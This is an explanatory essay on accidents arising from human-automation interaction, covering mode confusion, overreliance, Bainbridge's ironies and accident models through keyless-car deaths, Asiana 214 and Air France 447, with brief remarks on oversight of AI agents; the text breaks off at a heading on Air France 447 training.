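# Unintended outcomes when humans and automated systems interact: accident analysis and what it implies for AI deployment

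## How automation can cause harm without breaking, and how accidents are analysed

Automation is a machine or program that does all or part of a task a person used to do, such as an aircraft autopilot or an AI system that reads X-rays. A person usually still supervises the machine, directs it or takes over from it. This person is the operator, who may be a pilot, a driver, a clinician, a remote assistant or the user of a piece of software. Accidents can arise from the way the operator and the automation work together, even when every component works as designed. Psychologists and safety engineers have studied such accidents closely since 1979, when operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania misread a fault and part of the reactor core melted.

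Keyless cars are an everyday example of automation that can cause harm without breaking. The driver carries a fob that sends a radio signal, and starts or stops the engine with a button. Drivers of older cars had to turn the engine off before they could take the key indoors, but the driver of a keyless car can take the fob inside and leave a quiet engine running. In 2017 Fred Schaub did this in the garage attached to his Florida house, evidently believing that the car was off. Carbon monoxide from the exhaust spread through the house and killed him. In *Deadly Convenience*, an investigation for The New York Times, Jeans and De Puy Kamp (2018) used lawsuits, news reports and police and fire records to count 28 such deaths and 45 injuries in the United States since 2006. The true numbers could be higher, because no federal agency kept a full record.

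### What goes wrong between operator and machine

Schaub's death is a case of mode confusion, in which the operator believes the system is in one operating state when it is in another and behaves differently. Automation surprise is a wider term for any case where the automation does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator counted on. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to safety analysis, describes an example involving a Tupolev aircraft landing in Moscow in 2012. Thrust reversers slow an aircraft after touchdown, and on this one they would deploy only once switches had sensed weight on the wheels. The touchdown was soft, there was a crosswind, and the switches did not activate. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy as they always had, and called for high engine power to stop sooner. With the reversers not deployed, the power drove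 the aircraft forward until it hit a highway embankment.

A design assumption contributed to this accident. Design assumptions are things designers take for granted about users, surroundings or other equipment when they judge a system safe. Here, they assumed that a landed aircraft would press on its wheels hard enough to close the switches. They had a good reason for the interlock, since reversers are dangerous in flight. But field behaviour, meaning what the system and its users do in real operation, included very soft landings. Designers can guard against some mismatches like this by setting operating limits, the conditions in which they intend the system to work, such as a type of road, a range of speeds or a kind of task.

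Overreliance means depending on automation more than its performance warrants. One form, automation complacency, is checking an automated system too little because it usually works. Another, automation bias, is following an automated recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong. Consider a pharmacist whose software flags dangerous drug combinations and recommends doses. The pharmacist shows complacency if they stop checking for dangerous combinations because the software normally catches them, and so miss one it fails to flag. They show automation bias if they dispense ten times the proper dose because the software recommends it, despite having the patient's chart open on the desk. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues made the same distinction in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, which examined how people respond to an aid's first error after a long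 run of correct performance. They linked missing advice with complacency and incorrect advice with bias. A reminder to check may help a complacent pharmacist, but it may not help one with automation bias, who may have already checked.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The Three Mile Island accident led managers, designers and regulators to call for removing human operators from such systems, in order to eliminate human error. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explains why removing operators would not eliminate it. The paper deals mainly with process plants, with some examples from the flight deck.

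Bainbridge's argument begins with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and so automates as much as possible. But designers also make errors, and these can become a major source of trouble once the plant is running. The operator's job then consists of the tasks that were too hard to automate, an arbitrary collection for which the designer may have provided little support. These tasks usually include monitoring the automation and taking over when it cannot cope. Bainbridge argued that automation makes both of these duties harder.

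A handover is the passing of control or a decision from the automation to a person, or back. Taking over from the automation is one kind of handover, and it requires practised skill. When experienced process operators change a plant's output, they make few adjustments and the output moves smoothly to its new level, whereas beginners overshoot and the output swings around the target. Skill decay is the loss of an ability through lack of practice after automation takes over the task. It affects physical skills and also the knowledge an operator needs to diagnose a fault, because people recall best what they use often. An experienced operator can end up performing like a beginner. Yet a handover tends to come when something has already gone wrong, and the operator then needs more skill than usual. The operator also needs to know the current state of the plant. Bainbridge noted that operators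 of manually controlled plants might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but a sudden handover leaves no time for this.

Laboratory studies of vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. Engineers therefore add alarms, but someone must still notice when an alarm is broken. Managers may require the operator to keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge called the monitoring task impossible when a computer has been installed because it decides faster and better than a person, since the operator cannot check its decisions in real time.

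People who would not think of themselves as operators now do the same job. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by acting on software, files or accounts. Many agents show approval prompts, where a person allows or refuses an action before the agent takes it. Someone who answers dozens of these prompts in an afternoon, nearly all of them harmless, is doing much the same work as Bainbridge's plant operator.

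She suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators. She also argued that automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until operators can no longer control it. Where a failure would unfold within seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable. If engineers cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. Simulator training is also limited, because nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. She wrote that perhaps the final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

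Bainbridge's paper gives reasons to expect trouble but does not measure how often it occurs. Some experimental support already existed. *Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 tribute that Strauch, a retired accident investigator, published under Bainbridge's title, cites work by Wickens and Kessel in which people noticed system failures better when they controlled the system by hand than when they monitored automation. Strauch judged the ironies still unresolved after more than three decades. This evidence does not show that automation makes a system more dangerous overall. A plant can have fewer accidents after automation even if its operators are badly prepared for those that remain.

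### Misuse, disuse and abuse

Operators can also choose not to use automation. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley divided how people deal with automation into four categories. Use is when operators voluntarily switch automation on or off. Misuse is when they rely on it too much, which can lead to poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is when they neglect or underuse it. Abuse is when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effects on human performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product of the automation.

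*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of misuse and disuse. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. In a case of disuse, some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost their benefits.

Disuse can be rational. Parasuraman and Riley traced much of it to false alarms, and to designers who set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the dangerous condition is. In a hypothetical system, a fault occurs in one of every 10,000 hours of operation, and an alarm detects 99% of faults but also sounds in 1% of the hours without a fault. Over 10,000 hours, the alarm will sound about once for a real fault and about 100 times when there is none, so an operator who ignores it will be right about 99 times in 100. The designer could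 reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but the alarm would then miss more faults.

Under this scheme, the keyless car looks more like abuse than misuse. The makers removed a step that had protected drivers, and the drivers had not set out to rely on a machine to stop the engine. Regulators and engineers then spent years arguing over what should replace that step.

Safety researchers often describe the underlying problem as a gap between work as imagined, which is the job as designers, managers and procedure writers picture it, and work as done, which is the job as people carry it out. Leveson and Thomas report a small example from the University of Graz in Austria, where the rudder pedals in a flight simulator kept breaking even though they were the same as those in the certified aircraft. An aircraft's nose dips slightly as it comes to a stop. The simulator's software did not reproduce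 this dip, so pilots braked harder and longer. The best solution was to correct the software rather than blame the pilots, retrain them or buy stronger pedals.

The Danish researcher Erik Hollnagel, who did much to popularise this pair of terms, argues that safety work should study how people make things go right, often by adapting. He calls this approach Safety-II. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, replies that he concentrates on operators and nearly ignores the design of the technology around them, and that people also adapt in the wrong ways. The Graz case supports her argument, since the pilots adapted to the missing cue and broke the pedals.

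### Three ways to analyse an accident

An investigator's findings depend partly on the accident model they start from. The keyless car is a simple example, where three common models each lead to a different cause for the same death.

In the traditional model, an accident results from a chain of events, each directly caused by the one before. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a tank that corrodes and weakens after moisture gets in, then bursts under pressure, and the fragments injure someone. Engineers prevent the accident by eliminating an event or putting a barrier between two events. In the keyless car case, the driver walks away without pressing the button, the engine idles, gas enters the bedroom, and someone dies. Under this model, the cause is the driver's lapse, and the remedy is a reminder or a barrier further down the chain. The fire department in Palm Beach County, Florida,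 tried both by handing out carbon monoxide detectors and garage signs reminding residents to check that their car was off. Jeans and De Puy Kamp report that the department recorded a 30% fall in carbon monoxide incidents caused by vehicles from March 2016 to October 2017, after the campaign began. Event chains can suggest useful measures, although figures from one county without a comparison are weak evidence that the campaign caused the fall.

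Event chains work less well for calculating risk. To multiply probabilities along a chain, the analyst must assume that each event depends only on the ones immediately before it, and that failures follow a statistical pattern. Leveson and Thomas argue that failures involving software and people don't follow such a pattern. Software written to a mistaken requirement will do the wrong thing every time the same conditions arise.

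In *Human error*, the British psychologist James Reason (2000) compares defences to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that open, close and move. Harm usually occurs only when holes in many slices briefly line up. Reason attributes the holes to active failures, which are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the patient or system, and latent conditions, which are weaknesses further back. Wiegmann, Wood and colleagues describe latent conditions at three levels above the unsafe act: its preconditions, supervision and organisational influence. Larouzee (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, traces the model's growth over about ten years and credits John Wreathall with directly influencing it.

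An investigator who follows Reason would record the driver's lapse as the active failure and go on to ask why nothing caught it. There is plenty to find in the account by Jeans and De Puy Kamp:

- Toyota's engineers concluded that its cars lacked an adequate warning when the fob had left a running car. According to testimony in a lawsuit, the company rejected their proposals for flashing lights and a distinctive tone.
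- In 2011 the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), proposed a rule requiring extra beeps, at an estimated cost to the whole industry of under $500,000 a year. Carmakers opposed it, and by 2018 NHTSA had postponed it three times.
- Automatic shutoff was cheap as well. General Motors added it to cars in a 2015 recall for $5 each, but many older vehicles never received it.

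The cause now lies in decisions people made years earlier and far from the garage. Some of those holes are still open. NHTSA's *Bipartisan Infrastructure Law* page lists an automatic shutoff rule among the tasks Congress gave the agency in 2021. In November 2025, a letter released by Senator Markey's office complained that NHTSA had still not published the rule.

The Swiss cheese model is weak here because it makes the layers of protection look separate. In this case each party relied on another, so counting the layers would have overstated the protection. NHTSA said it was relying on carmakers to add warnings voluntarily, while Toyota answered criticism by pointing to its compliance with federal standards.

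The third model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), deals with relations of this kind. Nancy Leveson developed it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and it treats safety as a problem of control. Leveson starts by distinguishing safety from reliability. A chemical plant can produce its chemicals very reliably while polluting everything around it. An aircraft's weight is the sum of the weights of its parts, but safety is an emergent property, which arises from the way the parts interact with one another and with their surroundings. Leveson and Thomas cite a car rental company in Washington State that installed an anti-theft device to disable any car that moved with its engine stopped. When customers took the cars on ferries, the device worked as designed and disabled them, and the ferry system stood still until enough tow trucks arrived.

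An analyst using STAMP draws a control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what, the commands they use and the feedback they receive. Each controller, human or machine, has a process model, which is its picture of the process's current state and how that state can change. Accidents often happen when this model is wrong. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) describes four ways control can then become unsafe, and the keyless car can illustrate each.

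| Unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The driver leaves the garage without switching the engine off. |
| Given when harmful | An automatic shutoff stops the engine, and the air conditioning with it, while a dog waits in the car on a hot day. |
| Wrongly timed or ordered | The shutoff acts only after gas has reached the bedrooms. |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The warning beeps end before the driver notices them. |

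The dog example comes from a real dispute. According to *General Motors Quietly Installs Keyless Engine Shutoff*, an article on the website of the safety group KidsAndCars, NHTSA rejected automatic shutoff in 2011 partly because people leave pets in cars with the air conditioning or heating on. A remedy for one unsafe action can produce another, so analysts work through all four.

Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, says that any controller needs a goal that includes the safety constraints, a means of acting on the process, a means of observing it, and a model of it. The driver of a keyless car can act by pressing the button. The old key also provided a means of observation, since a driver with the key in hand could be confident that the engine was off. With keyless ignition, having the key no longer means the engine is off. Quieter engines removed another cue, and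 a few beeps were a poor substitute. In a STAMP analysis, the cause is a design that let the driver form a false model of the car and gave too little feedback to correct it. The regulator also had a feedback problem, having investigated only four fatal incidents through 2016.

Dobbe applies the same questions to AI. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, and an automated risk classification system played a part. Dobbe finds that the system used illegitimate inputs, that its model of the process left out what a false accusation would do to a family, and that no safeguard prevented such accusations. A more accurate classifier would have fixed only some of these problems.

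STAMP has drawbacks too. Leveson and Thomas say that STPA, the hazard analysis method built on it, found every scenario that older methods found and many more, in less time and for less money. They wrote the method's handbook, and their evidence is papers given at its own workshops, so the claim deserves some caution. The result also depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the system, which Leveson calls an abstraction that the viewer lays over the world. For example, an analyst who includes the industry and its regulator, rather than only the car and driver, will find a missing rule as well as missing feedback.

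### Hindsight and probable cause

Whichever model investigators use, they already know the outcome, which exposes them to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was. Dobbe, drawing on the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, connects this bias with the recurring habit of blaming operators, because it draws attention to what the operator did wrong and away from what made sense in the circumstances. Three beeps from a Toyota seem an unmistakable warning to someone who knows that Schaub died, but a driver with shopping in both hands may take them for one of the car's many routine beeps. Investigators can partly correct for the bias by reconstructing what the operator could see and hear at each moment, and what those signs would ordinarily have meant.

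The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent American agency that investigates air accidents and some road crashes, calls its conclusion about why an accident happened the "probable cause". The Board's task is to prevent the next accident, so it is a mistake to read the phrase as a verdict. In 2016 a Tesla driver died near Williston, Florida, when his car, steering itself under the company's Autopilot feature, ran into a truck crossing the road. The Board acknowledged errors by both drivers, and also found that the design of Tesla's automation allowed drivers to rely on it too much and disengage from driving for long periods. Engineers and regulators can use such a finding to decide what to change.

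A court deciding legal fault considers other questions, such as whether a party owed someone a duty of care, breached it and caused the loss by doing so, and opposing lawyers test the evidence. The Board's regulations describe its investigations as fact-finding proceedings without adverse parties, which do not determine anyone's rights or liabilities. Federal law (49 U.S.C. § 1154) also bars litigants from using the Board's accident reports as evidence in civil suits for damages, although courts may admit the factual records its investigators compile.

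## Asiana 214: pilots who believed the autothrottle was holding their speed

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 arriving from Seoul, struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco International Airport. Three of the 307 people on board died and 49 suffered serious injuries. The automation had worked as its designers intended. *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (NTSB, 2014) describes a case of mode confusion. The pilots believed the autothrottle, which moves the thrust levers to control engine power, was holding their speed, but it had stopped doing so more than a minute before the crash.

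### The approach

The pilot flying was an Airbus captain training to become a captain on the 777. Lacagnina (2014), in *Mismanaged Descent*, reports that he had 9,684 flight hours, including 33.5 on 777 training flights. An experienced 777 captain sat beside him, on his first flight as an instructor, and a first officer observed from a third seat. The airport's glideslope, a radio signal that guides aircraft down at the right angle, was out of service. The trainee captain had never flown a visual approach in a 777 without a glideslope, except in a simulator, and he told investigators that he found the prospect stressful.

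Albright's *Case Study Asiana Airlines 214* reprints the Board's second-by-second account. An air traffic controller told the crew to hold 180 knots until they were five nautical miles from the airport. The crew managed the descent badly, and at five miles they were about 400 feet too high and still had to slow down. Test pilots from Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, later tried to recover from the same position in a simulator and could not reach a stable approach by 500 feet without exceeding Asiana's limits on descent rate.

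At 11:26:26, at about 1,550 feet, the autopilot changed to "flight level change", a mode that takes the aircraft to the altitude the crew has selected. The trainee could not remember pressing the button, but investigators concluded that he did so to descend faster. Less than a minute earlier he had selected 3,000 feet, the altitude he would need for a go-around, in which a crew abandons the landing and climbs away, so the aircraft began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot, pulled the thrust levers back to idle and pushed the nose down. At 11:26:33 the autothrottle changed to a mode called HOLD.

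The aircraft slowed and reached its target of 137 knots just as it passed 500 feet. Asiana's rules required a go-around if the approach was not stable by then, but the crew continued. Although the speed was right and the aircraft was only slightly high, it was descending at 1,200 feet a minute instead of about 700, and its engines were turning at 24% when they should have been at about 56%.

Lights beside the runway show white when an aircraft is too high and red when it is too low. The trainee feared that four red lights would mean failing his training flight, so he raised the nose, which slowed the aircraft further because the engines were still idling. At about 200 feet the instructor saw a speed of around 120 knots and wondered whether the autothrottle was working. A low-speed alert sounded at 124 feet and 114 knots, 11 seconds before impact. Tests showed that a go-around at that moment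 would probably have avoided the crash. The instructor pushed the levers forward about four seconds later, and the aircraft hit the wall at 106 knots.

Two of the three passengers who died were not wearing seatbelts and were thrown from the aircraft. The Board judged that both would probably have survived if they had been wearing them.

### Why the autothrottle did not protect the speed

The automation on a 777 can control speed in two ways. The autothrottle can adjust engine power, or the autopilot can raise and lower the nose while the power stays at a setting suited to climbing or descending. In flight level change mode, the autopilot controls the speed. If the pilot overrides the thrust levers in this mode, the autothrottle changes to HOLD, cuts power to the motors that move the levers and leaves them where the pilot put them. Cox, one of the Board's investigators on the case, explains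 in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that HOLD was designed to let pilots adjust the power briefly without disengaging the autothrottle, as they had to on older Boeing models.

HOLD had been harmless earlier in the same descent. The autothrottle was in HOLD at 11:21:49, but the autopilot was controlling speed by raising or lowering the nose. When the trainee chose a different autopilot mode two minutes later, the autothrottle automatically returned to controlling speed. On the final approach, the autothrottle was in HOLD again and he had disconnected the autopilot, so the pilots had to control the speed themselves.

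Boeing's low-speed protection, which pilots call "wakeup", engages the autothrottle to restore speed if it stays below a threshold for one second. On this approach the threshold was 124 knots, and the aircraft fell below it about 20 seconds before impact, probably early enough for wakeup to prevent the crash. But wakeup does not operate in HOLD. An article from Informa Markets calls this a paradox, because an autothrottle that the pilot has disconnected can wake up, while one that is still connected, in HOLD, cannot. The trainee had been impressed by a simulator demonstration of wakeup, but according to Cox, it did not include the HOLD exception.

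The crew also came close to ending HOLD by accident. Flight directors display bars that show a pilot where to point the aircraft. If the autopilot is off and both pilots' flight directors are switched off at the same time, the autothrottle controls speed again. Asiana's pilots had an informal habit of switching both off on a visual approach and then turning one back on. Both pilots recalled the instructor doing this, but the flight data showed that his own switch stayed on throughout.

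| Time, height and speed | State of the automation | What the pilots believed |
|---|---|---|
| 11:26:26, about 1,550 ft, 172 knots | Flight level change begins a climb towards 3,000 ft. | The trainee expects less power and a faster descent. |
| 11:26:33, about 1,400 ft, 167 knots | The autothrottle enters HOLD with the levers at idle. | The trainee thinks it will control speed again once he lets go of the levers. |
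| 11:26:43, about 1,200 ft, 160 knots | One flight director stays on, so HOLD continues. | Both pilots think the instructor has switched off both flight directors. |
| 11:27:15, 500 ft, 137 knots | HOLD continues and the engines idle. | The trainee expects the autothrottle to add power and keep 137 knots. |
| 11:27:31, 219 ft, 122 knots | Wakeup cannot engage because of HOLD. | The trainee thinks the autothrottle guarantees a minimum speed. |

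The last of these beliefs probably came partly from flying his previous aircraft, the Airbus A320. He told investigators he thought the 777 had something like the A320's "alpha floor", which adds power when the aircraft becomes too slow.

When the autothrottle mode changed, the word HOLD appeared in green at the top of each pilot's main display, with a green box around it for the first ten seconds, but none of the three pilots noticed. The instructor had just been setting the flaps, and the trainee had not made the required announcement that he was changing mode. The Board did not find it surprising that the pilots missed the change, since research had shown that pilots often miss mode changes, especially unexpected ones.

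The falling speed did not look wrong at first, because the crew needed to slow to 137 knots. After they reached that speed, the instructor took about 17 seconds to notice that they were too slow, and the trainee took at least 24. William Bramble, the Board's human performance investigator, explained that people check automated functions less as their manual work increases, and direct their attention according to what they expect to happen (Rosenkrans, 2015, *Lasting Impact*). These pilots were busy with the landing checklist and the descent, and expected the autothrottle to maintain the speed.

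Two physical cues were also weaker than usual. A pilot normally trims the aircraft so that the control column needs little force, and then feels a pull if the aircraft slows. The trainee had not trimmed after disconnecting the autopilot and was already pulling with 15 to 20 pounds, so a few more pounds were hard to notice. The autothrottle on a 777 also physically moves the thrust levers. Albright suspects that the trainee did not have a hand on them, because otherwise he would have felt that they were at idle.

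### What the Board, Boeing and Asiana concluded

All four parts of the probable cause are crew errors. The crew mismanaged the descent, the trainee unintentionally deactivated automatic speed control, and the crew failed to monitor the speed and delayed the go-around. The first contributing factor the Board listed was the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training described inadequately. It also cited non-standard communication between the pilots, poor training in visual approaches, inadequate supervision by the instructor, and fatigue. *Asiana Flight 214*, an article in Aviation Week, stresses that the Board did not attribute the errors to incompetence.

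Boeing and Asiana had each sent the Board an account of the accident, and GeekWire quoted from both. Boeing said that every system had functioned as expected and that the aircraft had not contributed to the accident, which the crew could have avoided by following procedures and going around. This agreed with the company's design philosophy. John Cashman, its chief pilot on the 777 programme, told the inquiry that the autothrottle was there to aid crews, not to replace them (Claims Journal, 2014).

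Asiana conceded that its pilots had not maintained a safe speed, but it also blamed inconsistent automation logic, an alert that came too late, and the workload imposed by air traffic control. The Board accepted much of the argument about the automation but did not list air traffic control among the causes.

Boeing was right that the crew had time to act. Cox points out that the day was clear, the runway was in full view, and the instructor added power 28 seconds after the speed first dropped below target. If the crew had set normal approach power at 500 feet, he writes, they would have landed safely. But Boeing's argument also relies on crews abandoning unstable approaches. According to industry figures in the Board's report, crews continue about 97% of these approaches to a landing. Because pilots so rarely follow the go-around rule, it is a weak protection against mode confusion. Assumptions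 about how pilots would react were also important in the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX.

Other evidence suggested that the trainee's misunderstanding was not unusual. Robert Sumwalt, a Board member who partly dissented from the report, described an FAA test pilot with 500 hours on the 777 who was flying a Boeing 787 in 2010. The 787's autothrottle used essentially the same logic, and the pilot was alarmed when it failed to maintain speed in HOLD. After American and European regulators raised concerns, Boeing clarified its 787 manuals but not its 777 manuals. Several Asiana instructors also gave investigators wrong or uncertain answers about the system. These are individual accounts, not a survey, but the test pilot and instructors were better placed than most pilots to know how the autothrottle worked.

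### Research on automation surprise

In the late 1980s Earl Wiener recorded pilots of automated aircraft asking what the automation was doing, why it was doing it and what it would do next. Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings later used these questions to describe automation surprise. The trainee on flight 214 had two such surprises within about a minute. When the aircraft began to climb, he reacted in about three seconds, but he seems not to have worked out why it was climbing. The second surprise came when the thrust levers stayed still although he expected them to move, and nothing happened to catch his eye.

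Sarter and Woods (1993) brought together two studies of the flight management system, the computer that can steer an airliner along a programmed route. The first drew on pilots' experiences with the system in service. In the second, 20 airline pilots flew a simulated Boeing 737 through tasks that tested their knowledge of the automation and whether they kept track of its modes. The pilots generally coped with routine tasks. Most of their difficulties came from losing track of the mode and from gaps in their understanding, which showed up in unusual situations under time pressure. A pilot can fly for years without discovering such a gap, because ordinary flights seldom expose it.

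Sarter and Woods, in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, argue that each mode added to flexible automation gives the operator another option but also one more thing to understand and keep track of. An operator who loses track of the mode can make a mode error, an action that suits a different mode. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter in the book *Behind Human Error*, treats mode error as a breakdown of the human and machine together, since the system must also respond differently to the same action in different modes. For example, if a pilot pulls the thrust levers back to idle and lets go, the autothrottle moves them forward again when it is controlling speed but leaves them at idle in flight level change.

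*Investigating Mode Errors on Automated Flight Decks*, Sarter's later review of about twenty years of research, lists poor feedback and inadequate mental models among the main causes of mode errors. Pilots also learn much of what they know about automation after their formal training ends. Bramble cited a 2012 study in which 60% of pilots said they were not comfortable with their understanding of the system until they had flown in regular service for about three months.

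Mode confusion often leads crews to mismanage an aircraft's speed and height, according to *Mode Awareness and Energy State Management Aspects of Flight Deck Automation* (2008). The report still concludes that automation has contributed substantially to improving airline safety worldwide.

### Remedies

The NTSB issued 27 recommendations after the crash, many of them about rescue and firefighting. Its *Safety Recommendation* (2014) to Asiana asked the airline to reinforce the rule that pilots call out mode changes, to have experienced instructors observe new ones, and to tell pilots to switch off both flight directors when not following their guidance. It also asked for more manual flying, whereas Asiana's policy had been to use as much automation as possible. The NTSB thought that with more manual practice the trainee would probably have noticed the falling speed and added power. On Air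 France 447, pilots needed manual skill because the automation handed control back to them.

Training was the easiest remedy to introduce, and Asiana added straight-in visual approaches to its syllabus. But teaching pilots about exceptions in how the automation behaves has limits. One of Asiana's ground instructors had run into the HOLD problem several times and had warned his students about it, including the trainee on flight 214, who still believed that the autothrottle was always working. The instructor called the problem an "anomaly", although it was part of the design, and the airline did not put his warning in its manuals or ask Boeing about it.

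Better mode displays could help pilots who understand the modes but lose track of them. Researchers have designed an interface that shows what the automation is doing alongside the mode controls, so both pilots can examine and discuss it in one place. A clearer display would have been less useful to a pilot who did not know that HOLD disabled wakeup. The Board therefore also called for a simpler design, with fewer exceptions for pilots to remember.

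An effective low-speed alert would help regardless of what the pilots believed. The 777 had a low-speed alert, but its designers intended it for cruise, where a crew has far more height in which to recover. The Board recommended an alert for the approach that would account for speed, height and engine response time. On flight 214, the engines took about seven seconds to accelerate from idle to 92%, and by then the aircraft had reached the seawall.

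## Air France 447: automation that handed back control in an emergency

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on the night of 1 June 2009 when its airspeed probes failed, probably because ice crystals had blocked them. An alarm alerted the crew as soon as the autopilot disconnected, unlike on Asiana 214, where the pilots did not notice that the automation had stopped controlling their speed. Two copilots suddenly had to fly by hand without reliable airspeed readings, and they lost control. Within a minute the aircraft was stalling, and about three and a half minutes later it hit the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

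Search teams recovered the flight recorders from the ocean floor nearly two years after the crash. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's air accident investigator, the BEA, uses them to reconstruct the flight.

### The last 263 seconds

A Pitot probe measures the pressure of the oncoming air, from which computers calculate airspeed. The A330 has three heated probes, but a dense cloud of ice crystals can overwhelm the heating, usually for a minute or two. When the calculated speeds no longer agree, the autopilot disconnects and the flight controls change from "normal law" to "alternate law".

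A control law is the set of rules computers use to turn a pilot's sidestick movements into movements of the control surfaces. A wing stalls, losing lift, when its angle to the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, is too steep, and the pilot must lower the nose to recover. In normal law, the computers limit the angle of attack so that the aircraft cannot stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. Alternate law removes this protection and leaves the pilots with only a stall warning.

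The captain had left to rest about eight minutes before the autopilot disconnected. The pilot flying, in the right seat, had 807 hours on that type of aircraft, and the copilot monitoring him had 4,479.

| Seconds after disconnection | Aircraft | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (02:10:05 UTC) | The autopilot disconnects and alternate law takes effect. | The flying pilot takes control and pulls the nose up. |
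| 5 | The stall warning sounds briefly, then again three seconds later. | The monitoring pilot asks, "What is that?" |
| 11 | The aircraft is climbing. | The monitoring pilot says, "we've lost the speeds". |
| 31 | The left display shows the correct speed again, 223 knots. The aircraft is near 37,000 feet. | The flying pilot has lowered the nose at his colleague's request, but not enough to stop the climb. |
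| 46 | A continuous stall warning begins. | The flying pilot selects full thrust and raises the nose. |
| About 61 | All three speed displays agree, at 185 knots. | He continues to pull the nose up. |
| 97 | The aircraft is falling, soon at about 10,000 feet a minute. The stall warning stops. | The captain returns. |
| About 132 | The stall warning starts again. | The flying pilot lowers the nose. |
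| 263 | The aircraft hits the sea with its nose 16 degrees up. | |

The failure that started the accident was brief, with the left display showing the wrong speed for 29 seconds and the right display for at most 61 seconds.

### Why the handover was hard

The autopilot disconnected without advance warning, in a phase of flight when pilots have little to do but monitor. Bainbridge had warned that a sudden handover leaves an operator no time to get a feel for the process. The first obvious sign of trouble was the disconnection alarm, which did not indicate the cause. The BEA considers the pilots' surprise normal for any crew. The flying pilot was already uneasy. He had repeatedly brought up the storm zone ahead and wanted to climb above the cloud, but the captain had left without giving instructions for crossing the zone.

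As the autopilot disconnected, a gust rolled the aircraft 8.4 degrees in two seconds. In alternate law the sidestick moved the roll surfaces directly, while pitch control worked much as before, so the pilot had to handle roll and pitch differently. He moved the stick left and right almost from stop to stop, which kept the aircraft rocking, and pulled back at the same time.

False readings may have encouraged the pilot to pull back on the stick. On this version of the A330, a blocked probe also affects the altitude reading. The altitude on his display fell by about 330 feet, and the display may have shown a descent of 600 feet a minute. A pilot who believed those figures would raise the nose to stop the descent.

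There was little room for such a mistake at 35,000 feet, because the angle of attack in cruise is only about 1.5 degrees below the angle that sets off the stall warning. It was dark and the aircraft was in cloud, so the pilots had no clear horizon outside to show them how far the nose had risen.

The pilots also faced many alerts. A chime warning that the plane had left its selected altitude sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning. A central screen listed faults, and the crew had learned to consult it once the flight path was under control. The computers had detected that the airspeed readings disagreed, but the screen showed only the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, and none of the messages helped the pilots identify the airspeed problem. One line gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which could have suggested that the danger was flying too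 fast.

### How the stall warning could mislead

The stall warning depended on airspeed, so the blocked probes could affect it as well. The angle of attack that triggers the warning varies with speed. When all three probes iced up, the computers probably applied a threshold of about 10 degrees, meant for much slower flight, and this cut the first warnings short. The pilots heard only part of an alarm that should have lasted about five seconds.

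Second, the warning could not sound if all three measured speeds were below 60 knots. The vanes that measure angle of attack need enough airflow to work, and the designers wanted to prevent false alarms. Their assumption that low measured speeds meant too little airflow failed in a deep stall. At the end of the recording, the aircraft was moving forward at 107 knots and falling at about the same rate, a combined speed of roughly 150 knots. But Pitot probes face forward and read too low when air reaches them from far below the nose, so as the stall deepened, the measured speeds fell below 60 knots and the warning stopped.

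The stall warning cut out when measured speeds fell below 60 knots, which reversed the feedback to the crew. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the angle of attack decreased, the measured speeds rose above 60 knots and the warning sounded. When he raised the nose again, the speeds fell and the warning stopped. A pilot judging his actions by the alarm could conclude that lowering the nose was causing the stall and raising it was the way to recover. The warning restarted ten times in the last three minutes, and at least twice the flying pilot appears to have responded by pulling back.

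The 60-knot rule did not cause the stall, however. The stall warning had already sounded correctly for 54 continuous seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. By the time the warning became misleading, the angle of attack was around 40 degrees and the BEA doubted that the crew could still recover. The rule probably hindered the captain most, because he returned just as the warning stopped and had to work out what was happening from instrument readings that made little sense.

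The BEA offers several reasons why the copilots may have disregarded the long warning. People under a heavy workload tend to favour what they see over what they hear, and the marker that normally shows the stall speed had disappeared from the display. The aircraft was shaking, which on an A330 happens only near a stall, but some training material also associated shaking with excessive speed. The flying pilot said he had the impression of going fast, reduced thrust and tried to extend the speedbrakes. His colleague had announced the change to alternate law, but he may still have believed that the aircraft could not stall, which would have been mode confusion.

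### Training, the flight director and the crew

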